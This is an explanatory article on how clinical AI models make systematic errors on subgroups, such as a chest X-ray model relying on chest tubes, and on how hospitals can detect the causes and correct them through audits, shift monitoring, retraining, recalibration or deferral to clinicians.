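# Handling systematic errors in clinical AI: retraining the model or routing cases to clinicians

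## What systematic errors are and the two ways of handling them

Clinical AI systems are computer programs that take in a patient's images, measurements or notes and return a diagnosis, a risk score or text. Most of them learn from examples. Developers give the program past cases with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until the resulting model's output matches those answers reasonably well. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 1,247 AI-assisted medical devices by May 2025.

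Every clinical AI model makes mistakes. Random errors follow no pattern across patients, while systematic errors recur on an identifiable kind of case, such as elderly patients or films from one brand of scanner. Cases that share such a feature form a subgroup. Systematic errors concentrate harm on the same patients, and rerunning the model on the same film gives the same wrong answer. But they are also easier to act on, because a hospital that knows the pattern can roughly predict where the next error will occur and can change the model or send those cases to a clinician beforehand.

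### A model that recognises the treatment

Pleural effusion is a build-up of fluid around the lung. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest tube, which shows up clearly on an X-ray. Many of the films labelled "effusion" therefore show a tube, and a model can learn to recognise the tube. This is a shortcut, a feature that goes with the diagnosis in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. The model then does well on patients whom a doctor has already diagnosed and treated, but misses patients with fluid and no tube, who most need the diagnosis.

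Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, built a dataset around this example from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. They selected the training films so that the labels for effusion and for a support device agreed in 90% of cases, which meant a program could be right on 90% of the films by looking only for the device. Only 5,467 of the 112,100 training films showed an effusion without a device. The device label covers any support device, including chest tubes, and the selection made the link between devices and effusion stronger than it is in the full collection.

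The problem also arises without such selection. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air in the chest cavity, which is usually treated with a chest tube. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no tube. The team then measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one; 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a tube and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a tube, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on treated cases, which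 are usually benign, rather than on untreated ones, which can be fatal.

### Measuring the failure

To see how the average can look good, suppose a model with the chest-tube shortcut reads 1,000 films, 200 of which show an effusion.

| Kind of film | Films | Model correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, tube (treated) | 160 | 152 | 95% |
| Effusion, no tube (untreated) | 40 | 12 | 30% |
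| No effusion, tube | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| No effusion, no tube | 760 | 752 | 99% |
| All films | 1,000 | 940 | 94% |

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 94%. If the 60 errors were spread randomly, two or three would be on the 40 untreated effusions, but 28 are.

Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of diseased cases that the model detects (164 of 200, or 82%). Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears (776 of 800, or 97%). Their mean, the balanced accuracy, is 89.5%. The problem appears only when someone calculates sensitivity separately for treated patients (95%) and untreated patients (30%). The choice of measure within a subgroup also matters. Accuracy is higher on films without a tube (95.5%) than on films with one (88%), because the 760 healthy patients without a tube far outnumber the 40 sick ones.

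Accuracy, specificity and sensitivity can also differ widely in real models. Bissoto and colleagues trained a model to detect an enlarged heart and tested it on 22,281 X-rays. Its accuracy was 87% and its specificity 94%, but its sensitivity was 47%, so it missed more than half of the enlarged hearts. A model can also do worse on a subgroup without relying on a shortcut. A hip-fracture model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined had a sensitivity of 98.1% overall but 90.0% on subtle fractures, which made up 6% of the fractures in the test set.

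The remaining measures concern a model's confidence. Many models assign a probability to each possible answer, and confidence is the probability of the answer the model gives. A film with a 4% probability of effusion gets the answer "no effusion" with 96% confidence. (Jones and colleagues put confidence on a logarithmic scale, ½ log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the chosen answer. This value is zero when *p* is 50%, and using it doesn't change the ranking of cases.) Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs.

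In the example, the model flags 188 films, of which 164 show an effusion, and clears 812, of which 36 do. If it gives every flagged film an 87% probability of effusion and every cleared film 4%, it is well calibrated overall. But it is badly calibrated for the 32 cleared films with a tube, of which 8 (25%) show an effusion. Good overall calibration also doesn't help the 28 untreated patients with effusions whom the model clears with 96% confidence.

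Coverage is the share of cases that the AI handles itself. Suppose the hospital lets the model answer only when its confidence is at least 90%, and radiologists read the rest. The model keeps the 812 films it cleared, a coverage of 81%, and its accuracy on the films it handles rises to 96%. Those films still include all 28 untreated effusions that it missed, while the 12 it detected go to the radiologists. Real probabilities spread over a range, so the outcome is seldom this stark, but Jones and colleagues found in experiments that withholding uncertain answers can widen gaps between groups.

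Language models add a further difficulty because their errors come with explanations. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) asked five models that take in images and answer in text yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Two models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, detected none of 432 pneumothoraces and instead described fully expanded lungs in fluent prose. On an equal mix of films with and without pneumothorax, Qwen2.5-VL had an average confidence of 97.6% but was right half the time.

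These two models' accuracy over all seven findings in the test was barely above chance, so the average did not hide their errors. But the test set was half positive by design, and hospitals see far fewer positives. In a second dataset that Kale and Bajwa used, 22.2% of films showed a pneumothorax. A model that always answered "no" would score 77.8% there without finding a single case, and its high confidence would look better justified.

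### Retraining, deferral and the other responses

Retraining means changing a model's parameters with further data, from adjusting its last layer to training it from scratch. For the chest-tube model, the developer might add films of untreated effusions, or mark where the fluid is on each film. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, tried marking films for a pneumothorax detector. Every positive film in the final version's training data had an outline of the air-filled gap, checked by expert radiologists, compared with about half of the positive films for an earlier version. Between the two versions, the AUROC rose from 0.601 to 0.831 for patients without a tube and from 0.767 to 0.892 for patients with one, so the gap shrank from 0.17 to 0.06. The outlines may not account for all of the improvement, because the final version was also trained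 on films from more hospitals, including a small share from the hospital that supplied the test films. Still, retraining can remove much of a model's reliance on a shortcut. It takes data, time and new testing, and the old model's errors continue in the meantime unless someone handles them another way.

Deferral leaves the model as it is and routes a case to a clinician, who decides it instead of the AI. It needs a rule for picking the cases, such as the confidence threshold described above, which computer scientists call selective prediction. In learning to defer, developers train the rule on the errors of both the AI and the clinicians. A hospital that already knows the error pattern can also write the rule by hand, such as having a radiologist read every film without a chest tube. In the invented example, this rule would catch the untreated effusions, but it would send 800 of the 1,000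 films to radiologists and cut coverage to 20%. Deferral can start within days if clinicians are available to take the cases, and whether it helps depends on those clinicians. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence in medical vision-language models, argues that deferral moves error elsewhere without removing it.

Several other responses are open to a hospital, some of them cheaper:

- Recalibration adjusts the output probabilities or the decision threshold without changing what the model has learned. A lower threshold would catch some more untreated effusions at the price of more false alarms, and the model would still be looking for tubes.
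- Repairing the input helps where the fault lies in the image or the record. The heart model of Bissoto and colleagues had a sensitivity of 59% on films taken from back to front and 46% on films taken from front to back, a view that magnifies the heart's outline. Staff could retake some films in the better view, although part of the gap may come from differences between the patients.
- Narrowing the permitted use takes the affected cases out of the model's remit. US rules for triage software, reproduced by FindLaw, already require the labelling to describe the intended patients and any situations in which the device may fail.
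- Withdrawing the tool, at one site or everywhere, returns all cases to ordinary care. Vara, a Berlin company that sells AI for breast screening, has automated this step: its monitoring system returns a site to full reading by radiologists when detection rates or other signals leave set limits.

### Three uses of AI

What it means to defer a case depends on what the AI was doing with it.

Some clinical AI decides cases alone, without a clinician looking at them. The first such system in any field of medicine was IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease. In September 2026 Vara obtained European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist (The Next Web, *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*). Every other mammogram still goes to at least one radiologist. When AI is used this way, a clinician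 sees a case only if the system defers it. If the routing rule misses a systematic error, there is no further check, and each deferred case creates new work for someone.

When AI only advises, a clinician still reviews every case and makes the decision. The AI may mark a suspicious region, or also rate how suspicious it is. Deferring here means withholding that advice, which gives the clinician no extra cases but removes the help. The danger is wrong advice that the AI does give, because people tend to follow automated suggestions even when they are wrong, which is called automation bias. For example, a tired radiologist who correctly suspects an effusion may dismiss the suspicion after seeing a confident "no effusion" from the AI.

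AI that orders a worklist affects only how soon a clinician reads each case. Under US rules, such software "does not remove cases from a reading queue". *Evaluation of Computed-Aided Triage (CADt) Devices Using Queueing Theory*, an FDA poster by Thompson, Samuelson and colleagues, describes how films that the AI marks as positive go first, so that radiologists reach likely diseased patients sooner. Innolitics lists one product that does this for suspected pleural effusion, Annalise Enterprise CXR Triage Trauma, which has been on the US market since 2023. If a tool of this type had the chest-tube shortcut, treated patients would move up the queue and untreated ones would wait behind them, so a radiologist would still find the fluid, but later. The wait can be long compared with the reading. At the Munich hospital where Rueckel and colleagues worked, reports took about an hour and a half to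 appear, against one or two minutes to read a film. Since every case reaches a clinician anyway, a deferral rule can decide only where in the queue an uncertain film goes.

One product can combine all three uses. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* describes software that signs off normal chest X-rays by itself, ranks the others by priority and shows its findings to the radiologist as overlays. If the software missed an effusion, signing off the X-ray would close the case without a radiologist's review, whereas giving it low priority would delay that review.

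Official categories do not exactly match these uses. The American Medical Association maintains the codes that US doctors bill with, and its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, classifies medical software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous. The "autonomous" class has three levels. At Level I, a physician must still accept or reject the recommendation, which in the terms above is advice. At Level II, the software must allow a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it happens. At Level III, the software starts the action itself and continues unless a physician steps in.

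Evidence from one use of AI does not necessarily apply to another. The Next Web points out that the main study behind Vara's certification, with 463,094 women, tested AI as a support for radiologists, not as software that closes cases alone.

### Four yardsticks

These responses can be compared on accuracy, safety, workload and accountability, and a response that does better on one can do worse on another. An example is the hand-written rule that sends every film without a tube to a radiologist and lets the AI decide the rest alone.

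Accuracy has to be measured for the AI and the clinicians together, over all patients and within each subgroup. If the radiologists made no mistakes, the rule would raise accuracy from 94% to 97.6%, and the 24 remaining errors would all be on films with a tube. Safety depends on how much harm the errors do. The rule improves safety because the 28 misses it prevents are in patients whom nobody is treating, while a missed effusion usually matters less in a patient who already has a tube. The added workload could defeat the purpose of buying the software, because the rule sends 800 films to radiologists.

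Accountability concerns who is responsible for a wrong decision and whether anyone can reconstruct afterwards how it was made. A radiologist's signature settles much of this for the deferred films. This is less clear for the other 200, since the developer trained the model and the hospital chose which films the model would decide.

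## Finding the error pattern and its cause

A radiologist read through a pneumothorax model's errors and noticed that it was missing the condition in patients without chest tubes. This method works when the pattern is visible and someone has the time. A hospital can also compare the model's errors across patient groups already identified in its records, or use an algorithm to search the images for groups that nobody has named. If the hospital doesn't know the true diagnoses yet, it can at least check whether the incoming cases have changed.

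Fixing a systematic error requires finding its cause as well as its pattern, because the same low sensitivity can come from too few training films, wrong labels or a new scanner. A remedy for one of these causes may do nothing for another, or may make the problem worse.

### Audits by recorded attributes

The simplest way to look for an error pattern is to take cases with known diagnoses, split them by characteristics the hospital already records, such as age, sex, scanner or ward, and calculate sensitivity, specificity and AUROC for each group. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital platform that requires this kind of audit. No model can appear on clinicians' screens without a label showing its performance and calibration by age, sex, race or ethnicity and imaging protocol. Clinicians can also record that they disagree with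 an output, enter the right answer and flag a poor image, so the hospital builds up a file of errors to review.

Comparing a model's performance between patient groups requires a suitable measure. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), who present *meval*, a software toolbox for such audits, warn that some widely used measures depend on how common the disease is, so groups can differ on them even if the model works equally well in each. In their test on skin lesions, accuracy differed significantly between groups, mostly because cancer was more common in some than in others, but AUROC did not differ significantly.

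AUROC can miss a gap between groups because it measures how well a model ranks cases, regardless of the decision threshold. Sutariya and Petersen also tested a model on 1,757 chest X-rays. Among patients with a disease, the model wrongly reported "no finding" more often in some racial groups than in others, yet AUROC again showed no significant difference. The model ranked patients about equally well in each group, but the single threshold fell at a different point in each group's range of scores. A developer who sees this result should check the threshold before changing the model's parameters.

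This kind of audit can find error patterns only by attributes that someone has recorded. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of FDA-approved AI devices in which fewer than 19% came with results by age group and fewer than 4% with information on race or ethnicity. A recorded attribute can also be a proxy for another. Chest X-ray models often perform differently for men and women because support devices are more common in one group.

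When attributes are missing from the records, a developer can try to predict them from the image. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) train one classifier for each attribute, such as age band or image quality, and correct its probabilities using a small set of cases where the attribute is recorded. They then group the remaining cases by predicted attribute. The groups have names that clinicians understand, but the method only covers attributes that someone thought to include and that can be detected in the image.

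### How many cases an audit needs

Each group must contain enough diseased cases. For a sensitivity *s* measured on *n* diseased cases, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*).

If a model's measured sensitivity is 80% on 50 diseased cases, the margin is about 11 percentage points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be between 69% and 91%. With 500 cases, the margin shrinks to about 3.5 points. The margin is wider for the difference between two groups, at about 16 points if each group has 50 diseased cases and a sensitivity near 80%.

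Only diseased cases can be used to measure sensitivity, so audits of small groups are slow. If 5% of films show the disease and 10% of patients belong to the subgroup, a hospital has to collect 10,000 films to get 50 diseased cases from the subgroup. In the chest-tube example from the previous section, 40 untreated effusions were enough only because the gap in sensitivity was so large.

Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If a hospital makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level and there are no real differences, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference. Sutariya and Petersen's software therefore requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. It also lets the user leave out groups below a minimum size, and it compares each group only with its opposite, for example women under 25 with men of 25 and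 over. The stricter standard means that more real gaps go unnoticed. A sensible compromise is to treat the gaps found in the first audit as suspected and to test the worst of them on new cases.

### Discovering subgroups that nobody recorded

Subgroup discovery starts from the images and looks for names afterwards. Bissoto and colleagues tried it on CheXpert Plus, a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually rich records, using the enlarged-heart model described in the previous section. Their procedure has four steps:

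1. Extract features. A separate image model called CLIP, which learned from ordinary pictures rather than medical ones, turns each X-ray into a list of numbers that describe its appearance. A standard statistical method then shortens the list.
2. Cluster. An algorithm sorts the films into a preset number of groups, here 15, so that films in the same group look alike to CLIP and also receive similar predictions from the heart model.
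3. Compare performance. The team calculates accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC in each group and tests them against all the films outside it, with a correction for the number of comparisons.
4. Describe the groups. For every recorded attribute, the team checks whether it is much more or less common inside the group than outside, and then looks at sample films.

The first two steps don't require diagnoses, so a hospital can assign a new patient to a group before anyone knows whether the model is right about that patient.

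On the test films, the discovered groups differed from one another far more than the recorded ones did:

| | Recorded groups | Discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 17 | 15 |
| Films per group | 711 to 18,894 | 223 to 4,354 |
| Films showing an enlarged heart | 10% to 24% | 8% to 61% |
| Accuracy | 80% to 94% | 61% to 92% |
| Sensitivity | 39% to 60% | 10% to 98% |
| Groups with significantly different accuracy | 8 | 11 |

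Part of this spread comes from the method itself. The clustering uses the model's predictions, so it tends to group films that the model treats alike. A5, the group with the lowest accuracy, consists almost entirely of films that the model called positive, so its sensitivity is 98% and its specificity 2%. Its accuracy is therefore about the same as the share of its films that did show an enlarged heart, 61%. The group's AUROC was also low, at 0.67, but films are harder to rank when they all have high scores. A5 is thus weaker evidence of a hidden kind of patient than the raw figures suggest, although a hospital would still want to know that four in ten of these confident positives are wrong.

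Group A0 is more informative. Men with a high body mass index were especially common in it, and the model detected only 10% of its enlarged hearts, with a margin of 10 points. Auditing one attribute at a time would have missed this, since sensitivity was 48% in men and 47% in morbidly obese patients. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that clinicians assess patients with these characteristics themselves. But heavy men are only more common inside the group than outside it, so a rule covering all heavy men would select a different set of patients. Routing by cluster membership would be more exact, though clinicians could not easily check such a rule by eye.

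For some groups the team found no explanation. The model detected 22% of enlarged hearts in group A6, which had no strong link to any recorded attribute. The inflated confidence in A5 persisted after the team accounted for every recorded factor. Groups A4 and A14 both contained many films with support devices, yet sensitivity was 39% (with a margin of 18 points) in one and 15% in the other. Bissoto and colleagues recommend that a specialist look for a common feature in such a group's films. If the specialist finds none, the hospital can still send the group to clinicians, and the developer can keep it as a hard test for later versions of the model.

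The team also tried using a discovered group to reduce bias. Group A10 had the second-lowest accuracy, and many of its films showed a pacemaker, which suggested that the model was relying on pacemakers as a sign of an enlarged heart. The team retrained the model with a method that concentrates on the worst-performing group, using A10 membership as the only group label. Balanced accuracy on films with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. This approach is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to mark pacemakers in the training data. However, the pacemaker annotations covered only 200 test films, and a gain of 3.2 points on so few could be chance.

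A test with planted groups gives better evidence that the method finds real ones. Bissoto and colleagues added bright vertical lines to 80% of positive films and 20% of negative ones, added a hospital tag at the same rates, and trained a new model on the resulting set. Without any information about the marks, subgroup discovery separated all four combinations of line and tag with little mixing. An audit based on only one of the marks missed the larger gaps that the other caused. The marks were strong and easy to see, so passing this test is a minimum requirement and doesn't show how often the method would find a subtle pattern.

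The groups also depend on which model produces the features. When the team replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images and text, the performance gaps stayed about as large, but four of the 15 groups were now linked to lung disease, up from none. One of the new groups, with many older patients, had a sensitivity of 17%. A developer who runs the procedure once will therefore find only some of the weak spots.

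In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) likewise found that clusters based on appearance match demographic groups poorly. They sorted skin images into seven clusters, in which the share of malignant lesions ranged from zero to 66%. The clusters' agreement with sex was 0.49 and with age group 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match. Even so, five of six training methods left a smaller gap between demographic groups when they balanced performance across such clusters than when they used demographic labels.

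Li and colleagues object that clinicians may not be able to tell from clusters of this kind what failed or why. The unexplained groups in the heart study support this objection. Cluster discovery is a good way to find where a model is weak, but it doesn't replace the audit by recorded attributes, and someone who knows the disease still has to look at the images.

### Detecting change before outcomes are known

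Measuring performance requires true diagnoses, which can take weeks or months to arrive. In the meantime, a hospital can look for dataset shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) describes how to do this by comparing recent images with a reference set that represents the data the developer used to validate the model.

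They compare the old and new data in two ways. The first uses the model's output probabilities. If high probabilities become more frequent, the disease may have become more common. A statistical test finds the largest gap between the old and new distributions and checks whether chance could explain it. The second uses the images. A separate network, trained without diagnostic labels, turns each image into features, and another test measures how far apart the old and new features are on average.

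The output test and the feature tests detect different kinds of change. When the team altered the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients, the output test detected fewer than 5% of the changes. With 250 examinations, it detected 25% of changes in mammography scanner, while nearly all the feature tests detected at least 80%. The feature tests were worse at detecting changes in prevalence, finding fewer than half on average. With 1,000 images, the two kinds of test combined detected more than 80% of nearly every kind of change, and on most datasets they gave a false alarm about 5% of the time.

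The method then identifies the kind of change. It estimates the disease's current prevalence from the model's outputs, resamples the reference set to match, and repeats the comparisons. If the features no longer differ, changed prevalence explains the shift. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed, and prevalence has changed too if resampling removed a difference in the outputs. The method correctly identified 85% of changes in prevalence with 500 images, and 89% of changes in equipment with a similar amount of data. It needed 1,000 images to identify 85% of mixed changes.

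These results come from shifts that the team created by resampling public datasets, and changes in a hospital are rarely so clear-cut. The method also can't distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, since both alter the images. Investigators have to check equipment logs and patient records to find out which one changed.

Not every shift does harm. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to monitor a model without using patient outcomes. The model predicts death in hospital, and the test used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The method detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, and after these changes the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. It detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of another test,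 troponin. A long window can average out a sudden change. The method did not detect the start of the pandemic over the period as a whole, but it did in April 2020 when the team looked at 14 days at a time.

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports a case in which tissue images shifted without any meaningful loss of performance, and proposes monitoring the model's confidence instead. A general drop in confidence relative to a reference set often accompanies a drop in performance. Monitoring confidence is useful when a model becomes less confident on unfamiliar images, but it would miss systematic errors made with high confidence.

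More importantly, none of these monitors can find an error that was there from the beginning, because they compare the present with the past. The chest-tube model would keep missing untreated effusions while its inputs, outputs and confidence stayed as they were during validation.

### Wrong labels and wrong targets

Once a hospital has found a weak group, it makes sense to check the labels first, because every other test counts errors against them. The direct way is to have experts relabel a sample of cases from the weak group and from elsewhere, without seeing the original label or the model's answer. If they overturn many more labels in the weak group, some of the model's apparent errors there are labelling errors. The sample must include cases on which the model and the label agree, because if experts review only the disagreements, every correction they make will favour the model.

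Experts often disagree, particularly about borderline cases. In *High Time for Pathology AI*, Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) list several ways to set the reference for such cases: a consensus of several pathologists, an additional laboratory test, or the patient's later outcome, if available. Training on corrected labels can fix the model's mistakes, while further training on the old labels will only reinforce them.

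A label can also be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. The best-known case is a commercial program that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined it at one academic hospital. The program was supposed to find patients with complex health needs, but its developer had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs, on the reasonable assumption that sicker patients cost more.

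The program's scores were well calibrated for costs in both groups, meaning that Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But at a given level of illness, Black patients generated on average $1,801 less in costs per year, partly because they faced more obstacles to getting care. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients therefore had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Blood pressure, blood sugar and other measurements also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Selecting patients by their number of chronic conditions would have raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

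Comparing the scores with an independent measure of what the hospital wanted to know revealed the error. Relabelling would not have found it, because the costs were correct. Based on this result, Obermeyer and colleagues kept the same data and training process but replaced the target with a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost. In the manufacturer's national data, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score, and the new target cut this excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

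Deferring to clinicians does not fix a wrong prediction target if they work from the same scores. In this case, doctors, prompted by the program, made the final decision on most enrolments but corrected little of the bias. Of the enrolled patients, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

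### Too few examples, or too little information

If the labels hold up, the developer can ask whether more data would help. The test is a learning curve. The developer trains the model several times on random samples of increasing size and measures the error in the weak group each time. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, describe the usual shape of such a curve as

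error = *αn*^(−*β*) + *δ*,

where *n* is the number of training examples from the group, *α* and *β* determine how fast the error falls, and *δ* is the floor that remains however many examples the developer adds.

Suppose the error in a subgroup is 30% with 500 examples, 24% with 1,000 and 20% with 2,000. A curve that levels off at 10% fits these figures and predicts an error of 15% with 8,000 examples, so collecting more cases is worthwhile. If the error instead stays near 30% as examples are added, more cases of the same kind will help little. Predictions far beyond the existing data are unreliable, because it is hard to estimate where the error will level off while it is still falling.

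A group's size alone is a poor predictor of its error rate. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error of five ethnic groups, though they made up only 3.4% of the sample and White patients made up 70.8%. Some differences between groups shrank with more training data, but the errors appeared to level off above zero.

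One possible explanation for a flat curve is that the model is too simple to fit both groups well, in which case a more flexible one can help. Another is that the input lacks the information that separates sick patients from healthy ones. If two patients look identical in the data and only one of them is ill, no model can be right about both. Chen and colleagues prove that when the input is less informative for one group than for another, equalising the errors requires either new measurements or a model that performs worse than the best achievable one.

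Chen and colleagues grouped the intensive-care notes by topic to find where those measurements are needed. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, so these patients are a natural group in which to look for missing variables.

Clinicians can help show whether the model's input lacks necessary information. The hospital gives several of them exactly the input the model receives and checks how far they agree with one another and with the confirmed diagnosis. Then it adds something the model lacks, such as a second view or a blood result. If agreement is poor at first but improves sharply with the extra information, the original input was probably insufficient. This is strong evidence but not proof, since models can sometimes detect things in an image that clinicians can't see.

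The result also matters for routing, because a radiologist who sees only the same film as the model may do no better. Deferral helps with these cases only if the clinician can examine the patient, order a test or read the history.

### Shortcuts

A developer can test for a shortcut by removing the suspected cue. For the chest-tube model, the developer would digitally erase the tube from films of treated effusions and run the model again. The fluid is still there, so a model that recognises fluid should give nearly the same answer. If sensitivity drops from 95% towards the 30% seen in untreated patients, the model was relying on the tube. The developer can also add a tube to healthy films and count the new false alarms.

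Editing an image can itself affect the model's output, so the developer should also erase a patch of similar size elsewhere on the film as a control. When editing isn't feasible, the developer can compare patients with and without the cue who are otherwise alike, especially in how severe the disease is. Severity matters because untreated effusions may be smaller and harder to see than treated ones, in which case the model would miss more of them even without a shortcut.

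An association alone, such as the one between pacemakers and group A10, is weaker evidence of a cause. Bissoto and colleagues note that their analysis does not establish what caused the gaps.

Further training can correct a shortcut if the new data break the link between the cue and the disease. More data with the same link will not. For instance, doubling the chest-tube training set that Jones and colleagues built with more of the same kind of data would leave the shortcut just as effective.

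### Changed prevalence, equipment or practice

If a model used to work well and no longer does, the patients or images it receives have probably changed. The hospital should plot performance by date and by machine and compare the plot with records of new scanners, software updates and changes to admission policies. The methods of Roschewitz and colleagues can then suggest whether disease prevalence or the images have changed, and the hospital can check the result against a small sample of recent cases with confirmed diagnoses.

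When only prevalence has changed, sensitivity and specificity stay about the same, but the model's probabilities no longer match how often patients have the disease. When 20% of patients had an effusion, 87% of the films the chest-tube model flagged showed one. If the model moves to a clinic where 5% of patients have an effusion, and nothing else changes, only about 59% of its flagged films will show one. Recalibration is usually enough to fix this. Differences in prevalence can also cause a systematic error within one hospital, if a disease is much rarer in one ward than in another and both use the same probabilities.

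A change in the images needs a different correction from a change in prevalence. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that recalibrating for prevalence when the real cause is a new scanner can seriously damage calibration, because the correction assumes that diseased and healthy images still look as they did before. A pathology laboratory can test for a scanner effect directly by scanning the same slides on the old and new machines and comparing the model's answers. Changes in staining and tissue preparation can shift the images in a similar way.

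Software that standardises colours can reduce such differences, but Yousef and colleagues point out that it cannot make up for a training set that lacks rare or subtle forms of a disease, or for laboratories that label cases differently. If standardising the colours doesn't restore performance, the developer can retrain the model on images from the new equipment.

Changes in practice are easier to overlook because the machines stay the same. At the Toronto hospital where doctors changed how often they ordered two blood tests, the meaning of a missing result may also have changed. Staff can check for this by comparing how often each input is present before and after the drop in performance. Restoring the old data feed or retraining on recent records may fix the problem.

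### Matching the remedy to the cause

A weak group can have more than one cause. A rare condition may have both few training examples and unreliable labels, and more examples may then help only once the labels are corrected. Checking dates, machines and a sample of labels takes days, whereas a learning curve requires access to the training data and many training runs, which usually only the developer can provide. A hospital that has bought a closed product may have to stop after the first few tests and pass its findings to the developer. Meanwhile, it can defer the affected cases to clinicians, which requires knowing where the model fails but not why.

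| Cause | Test | Can further training correct it? | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Experts relabel a sample blind and overturn more labels in the weak group | Only with corrected labels | Correct the labels, then retrain |
| Wrong target (such as cost for need) | Scores match the label but not an independent measure of health | Only with a new target | Choose a better target, then retrain |
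| Too few training examples | Error in the group is still falling on the learning curve | Yes | Collect more cases from the group |
| Information absent from the input | The learning curve is flat, and clinicians agree only when they get more information | Not without new inputs | Add a measurement or view, or defer to a clinician who can obtain it |
| Shortcut | The answer changes when the developer removes the cue | Yes, if the new data break the link | Retrain on cases where cue and disease come apart |
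| Changed prevalence | Sensitivity and specificity hold, but probabilities no longer match outcomes | Usually unnecessary | Recalibrate |
| Changed equipment or practice | Performance drops at a known date or on one machine, and the inputs differ | Yes, with recent data | Standardise or repair the input, otherwise retrain |

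## Correcting the model by recalibration and retraining

A developer who knows why a model fails on some patients can correct it with changes that range from moving the score at which it raises an alarm to training a new model from scratch. It makes sense to try smaller changes first, because they need fewer cases, leave more of the tested model as it was and are easier to undo.

| Update | What changes | What the developer needs |
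|---|---|---|
| New threshold | The score that triggers an alarm | Recent cases with confirmed diagnoses |
| Recalibration | The probabilities attached to the scores | The new prevalence, or recent cases with confirmed diagnoses |
| Last-layer retraining | How the model weighs the features it has already learned | A small set of cases, balanced between groups |
| Fine-tuning | Some or all parameters, starting from their present values | More cases from the affected group, and some from the others |
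| Group-robust training | Some or all parameters, with the worst group counting most | A group label on every training case |
| Full retraining | All parameters, from scratch | The whole training set, corrected or enlarged |

### Moving the threshold

Adjusting the decision threshold trades sensitivity against specificity without changing how the model ranks patients. This is enough when the model still ranks sick patients above healthy ones but its scores have shifted up or down.

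On 55,916 examinations from a breast-screening service in north-east Scotland, a commercial mammography AI would have recalled 48% of women for further tests at the vendor's preset threshold, while the service itself recalled 5%. A threshold set for the site lowered the AI's recall rate, but the rate then jumped on a different date for each of four mammography machines. The dates matched a software upgrade on the machines; the AI had not changed. Its monthly recall rate was 8% to 13% before the upgrade and 24% to 39% afterwards, while the radiologists' rate hardly moved. With a separate threshold for each version of the machine software, the AI recalled 13% of women and flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that the service had found, 21 fewer than at the preset threshold.

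Google's mammography AI also needed its threshold recalibrated, because live data had shifted from the data used in earlier testing. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports good results on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. The shift appeared when 12 sites then ran the system on 9,266 new cases without letting it influence care.

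A hospital can also set different thresholds for different groups. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme with three makes of machine. A single threshold flagged 23.5% of the Siemens films but only 5.0% of the Philips films, and it missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips machine. Separate thresholds reduced the share of films flagged overall from 18.6% to 12.7%. They caught four more cancers on the Philips machine but two fewer on the Siemens machines.

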